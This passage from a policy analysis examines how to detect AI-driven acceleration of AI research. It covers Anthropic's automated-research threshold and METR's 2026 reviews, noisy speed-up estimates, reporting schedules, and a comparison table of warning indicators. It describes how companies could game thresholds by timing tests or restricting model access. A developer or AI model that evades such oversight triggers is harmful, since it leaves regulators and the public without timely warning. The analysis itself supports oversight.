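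OpenAI's rule has a similar problem. It requires a fivefold speed-up to last "several months", and its example of such a speed-up is a new generation of models in four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would go through about three more generations while it waited to see whether the speed-up lasted.

### The Anthropic case

Anthropic's threshold was the first of these to be seriously tested. In February 2026 the company was still using an older version and decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report from that month that covered automated research, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff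 survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for more leading indicators.

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered February to July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, to which the public report added "but not yet by a factor of 2."

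The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in this version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

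In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Anthropic was already changing its position. Mowshowitz notes that the company's estimate had been at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model. In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, read the evidence and the policy and concluded that the company had already crossed it.

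In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling.

Almost four months passed between the July models and that statement, which at twice the old pace is nearly eight months' worth of progress. Anthropic could arguably have invoked expected progress in August. Its estimate was already just below two, and according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), it reported signs of acceleration. Perhaps it didn't because it believed the estimate was probably too high.

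Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that under the earlier policy, the company would stop training beyond a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced this rule in February 2026 with more flexible responses. The current policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review. Most of these measures would be useful even before anyone could be sure that progress had doubled.

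### A noisy estimate and a sharp line

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, it is less than half a point, and a single model's score can be wrong by several times that. METR's main estimate in November was 1.9, with an error range extending well above 2. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, before allowing for doubts about the method.

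A yes-or-no answer to whether the speed-up exceeds two doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.7 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3. Each estimate then has a 16% chance of exceeding two by chance, and with four independent estimates there is a 50% chance that at least one does. If the true speed-up is 2.3, each estimate has a 16% chance of falling below two. A company that wants to avoid the threshold could also keep trying methods until one gives 1.9, and a critic could do the same to get 2.1.

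The result also depends on who has to prove what. Suppose the true speed-up starts at 1 on 1 January and rises by 0.1 a month, so it reaches two on 1 November. With the same errors, there are three obvious rules:

- *Act unless the company can show with 95% confidence that the speed-up is below two.* The rule typically triggers at an estimate of 1.5, around the start of June.
- *Act when the best estimate reaches two.* This is around the start of November.
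- *Act only with 95% confidence that the speed-up is above two.* This takes an estimate of 2.5, around the start of April the next year.

The first and last are ten months apart, even though the threshold and the data are the same. None of the three written thresholds specifies how sure the company must be about the size of the speed-up. Anthropic's threshold is permissive about the cause, requiring only that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling.

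It would help to publish the estimate, its range and the probability that the true value is above the threshold. Anthropic could also set smaller responses for lower values. It writes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements may be sensible.

Acting on expected progress removes some of the delay. If the speed-up rises by 0.1 a month and a company can forecast progress three months ahead, it can act when the speed-up is 1.7 instead of 2. But outsiders can't check a forecast that depends on unreleased models, which makes the company's decision harder to verify.

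### Reports on fixed dates

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. In the interview summarised by Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra points out that a company could keep its best model secret and release products only slightly better than its competitors'. She proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, for abilities such as cybersecurity and software engineering. She also wants to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews with little human involvement.

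A fixed reporting schedule works less well as progress speeds up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the gap between Anthropic's risk reports as three to six months. At twice the old pace, six months brings a year's worth of progress. But testing more often can make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Simple scores could be published more often than a full risk assessment, which ran to 186 pages in August. A company could also report every three months or whenever its best score rose by 3.5 points, whichever came first. If the score rose by 14 points a year, reports would still come every three months. At 28 points a year, they would come about every six and a half weeks.

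Companies have commercial reasons to object to disclosure, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The worry about helping competitors is legitimate, since a detailed account of what made research faster could speed up everyone else and shorten the time available to respond. That worry is a weaker reason to withhold a single score, which would show competitors how far ahead a company was but not how it got there.

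Cotra considers two compromises. Companies could send their figures to an outside organisation that published only an industry average, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess which one was responsible for a result. If three companies average 160 and one of them scored 157, it can work out that its two rivals average 161.5. Alternatively, a government agency could collect the figures in confidence, as central banks do with information from financial institutions. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret the data fast enough or raise the alarm credibly. The best indicators are also still changing, and she thinks working out what they mean requires open scientific discussion. She compares confidential reporting to fighting COVID-19 with only governments able to see the epidemiological data.

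Confidential reports might shorten the publication lag but slow the decision, because officials would have to persuade people who couldn't see the evidence. Public reports would have to leave out some of the most informative data. There is a case for having both. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) suggests, among other options, a two-tier system in which the government receives detailed figures and the public receives general ones. The report, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is based on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

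The workshop participants disagreed about how much reporting should be compulsory. Existing rules, such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, do little to reveal how far companies have automated AI research. The US government could use existing powers to demand the information. But companies already share some of it informally, and a legal duty might lead them to let lawyers decide what to release. A law could also lock in indicators that soon become outdated. Toner and colleagues therefore include softer methods, such as informal requests and invited testimony. They also suggest protecting employees who report alarming but legal developments, since most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct.

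More information might not produce agreement. At the workshop, both people who expected rapid automation and people who expected a plateau could explain away contrary evidence. The first group saw each obstacle as a temporary flaw in the tools, while the second saw each success as confined to tasks that happened to be easy to automate. If officials are divided in the same way, they could have excellent data and still take months to decide, which is another reason to agree on triggers before the data arrive.

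### Gaming and false alarms

A company that knows a score will trigger costly measures has a reason to keep the score down. It could wait until the day after a reporting date to test its best model, or argue that a model still in training doesn't count. A reporting rule could count a model from when most employees can use it, as METR did. But a company could still give a strong model to only a few staff, so an auditor would need to see who was using which models. Companies may also want to exaggerate. Toner and colleagues note that companies can share information selectively to support a story that attracts investors.

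Outside review makes either kind of distortion harder, but someone has to request it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request an external review of risk reports. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed that report as part of its larger assessment.

False alarms also have a cost, and it depends on the response. Someone who wants to minimise expected losses should act when:

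probability that the alarm is real > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + net benefit of acting on a real one)

If a needless one-month pause costs $1 billion and a timely one has a net benefit of $9 billion, a pause is worthwhile when the probability that it is needed exceeds 10%. If the net benefit is only $1 billion, the probability has to exceed 50%. Better record-keeping might cost $10 million if needless and have a net benefit of $990 million if needed, so the probability would only have to exceed 1%. Nobody knows the real figures, but cheap and reversible measures need less evidence than expensive ones.

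The downside of a pause also depends on competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Forethought makes an exception to its proposed speed limits for a company that would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. But every company may believe that its rivals are less cautious, so the exception could leave a trigger with no effect unless someone outside the company decides when it applies. Forethought also recommends at least a temporary pause while a company checks whether AI caused a speed-up and whether it will last. This limits the harm from a false alarm, though a company that has several false alarms may start to ignore all alarms.

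### The indicators compared

The table uses the example from the start of the section. The rate of AI progress doubles on 1 July 2030 and stays at that level, with software progress tripling, and output follows the standard burst from January to June 2031. Statistics come out on their usual schedules, hours worked don't change, and AI companies publish scores two weeks after the end of each period. Deciding and acting takes five months, so a signal has to arrive by the end of January 2031.

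| Indicator | First signal | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term interest rates | Possibly years ahead, possibly never | Rates move for unrelated reasons |
| Yearly expert survey on peak growth | When forecasters bring their dates forward | Experts underestimate AI progress |
| Anthropic's threshold | When the company expects a doubling | The company's forecast is wrong |
| Best internal scores, monthly or by calendar quarter | Mid-October 2030 | A one-time jump looks like an acceleration |
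| Forethought's 6-month rule | 1 November 2030 | A lucky streak looks like the effect of AI |
| Weekly Economic Index | Early February 2031 | Layoffs push the index down despite rising output |
| Quarterly GDP growth | End of April 2031 | A spike looks like a step |
| Forethought's 18-month rule | 1 May 2031 | A sudden change gets too far ahead |
| CUSUM on quarterly productivity | Early May 2031 | The rule misses smaller bursts |
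| GDP 15% above a year earlier | End of July 2031 | A spike looks like a step |
| Outside assessment as slow as METR's in 2026 | August 2031 | Readers can't check redacted evidence |
| Calendar-year GDP growth | End of January 2032 | Part of the burst appears in the following year |
| Ten-year average growth, 2030–40 | January 2041 | The burst looks like steady growth of 5.5% |
| Christiano's doubling test | Never | The burst doesn't count as a takeoff |
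| OpenAI's fivefold speed-up | Never | A doubling is too small to count |

The order depends on the assumption that AI development speeds up six months before output does. If both sped up on 1 January, the internal scores would give their first signal in mid-April, only two weeks before GDP and more than two months after the weekly index. No measured signal in the table would then arrive by the end of January, and only forecasts or asset prices could give enough warning.
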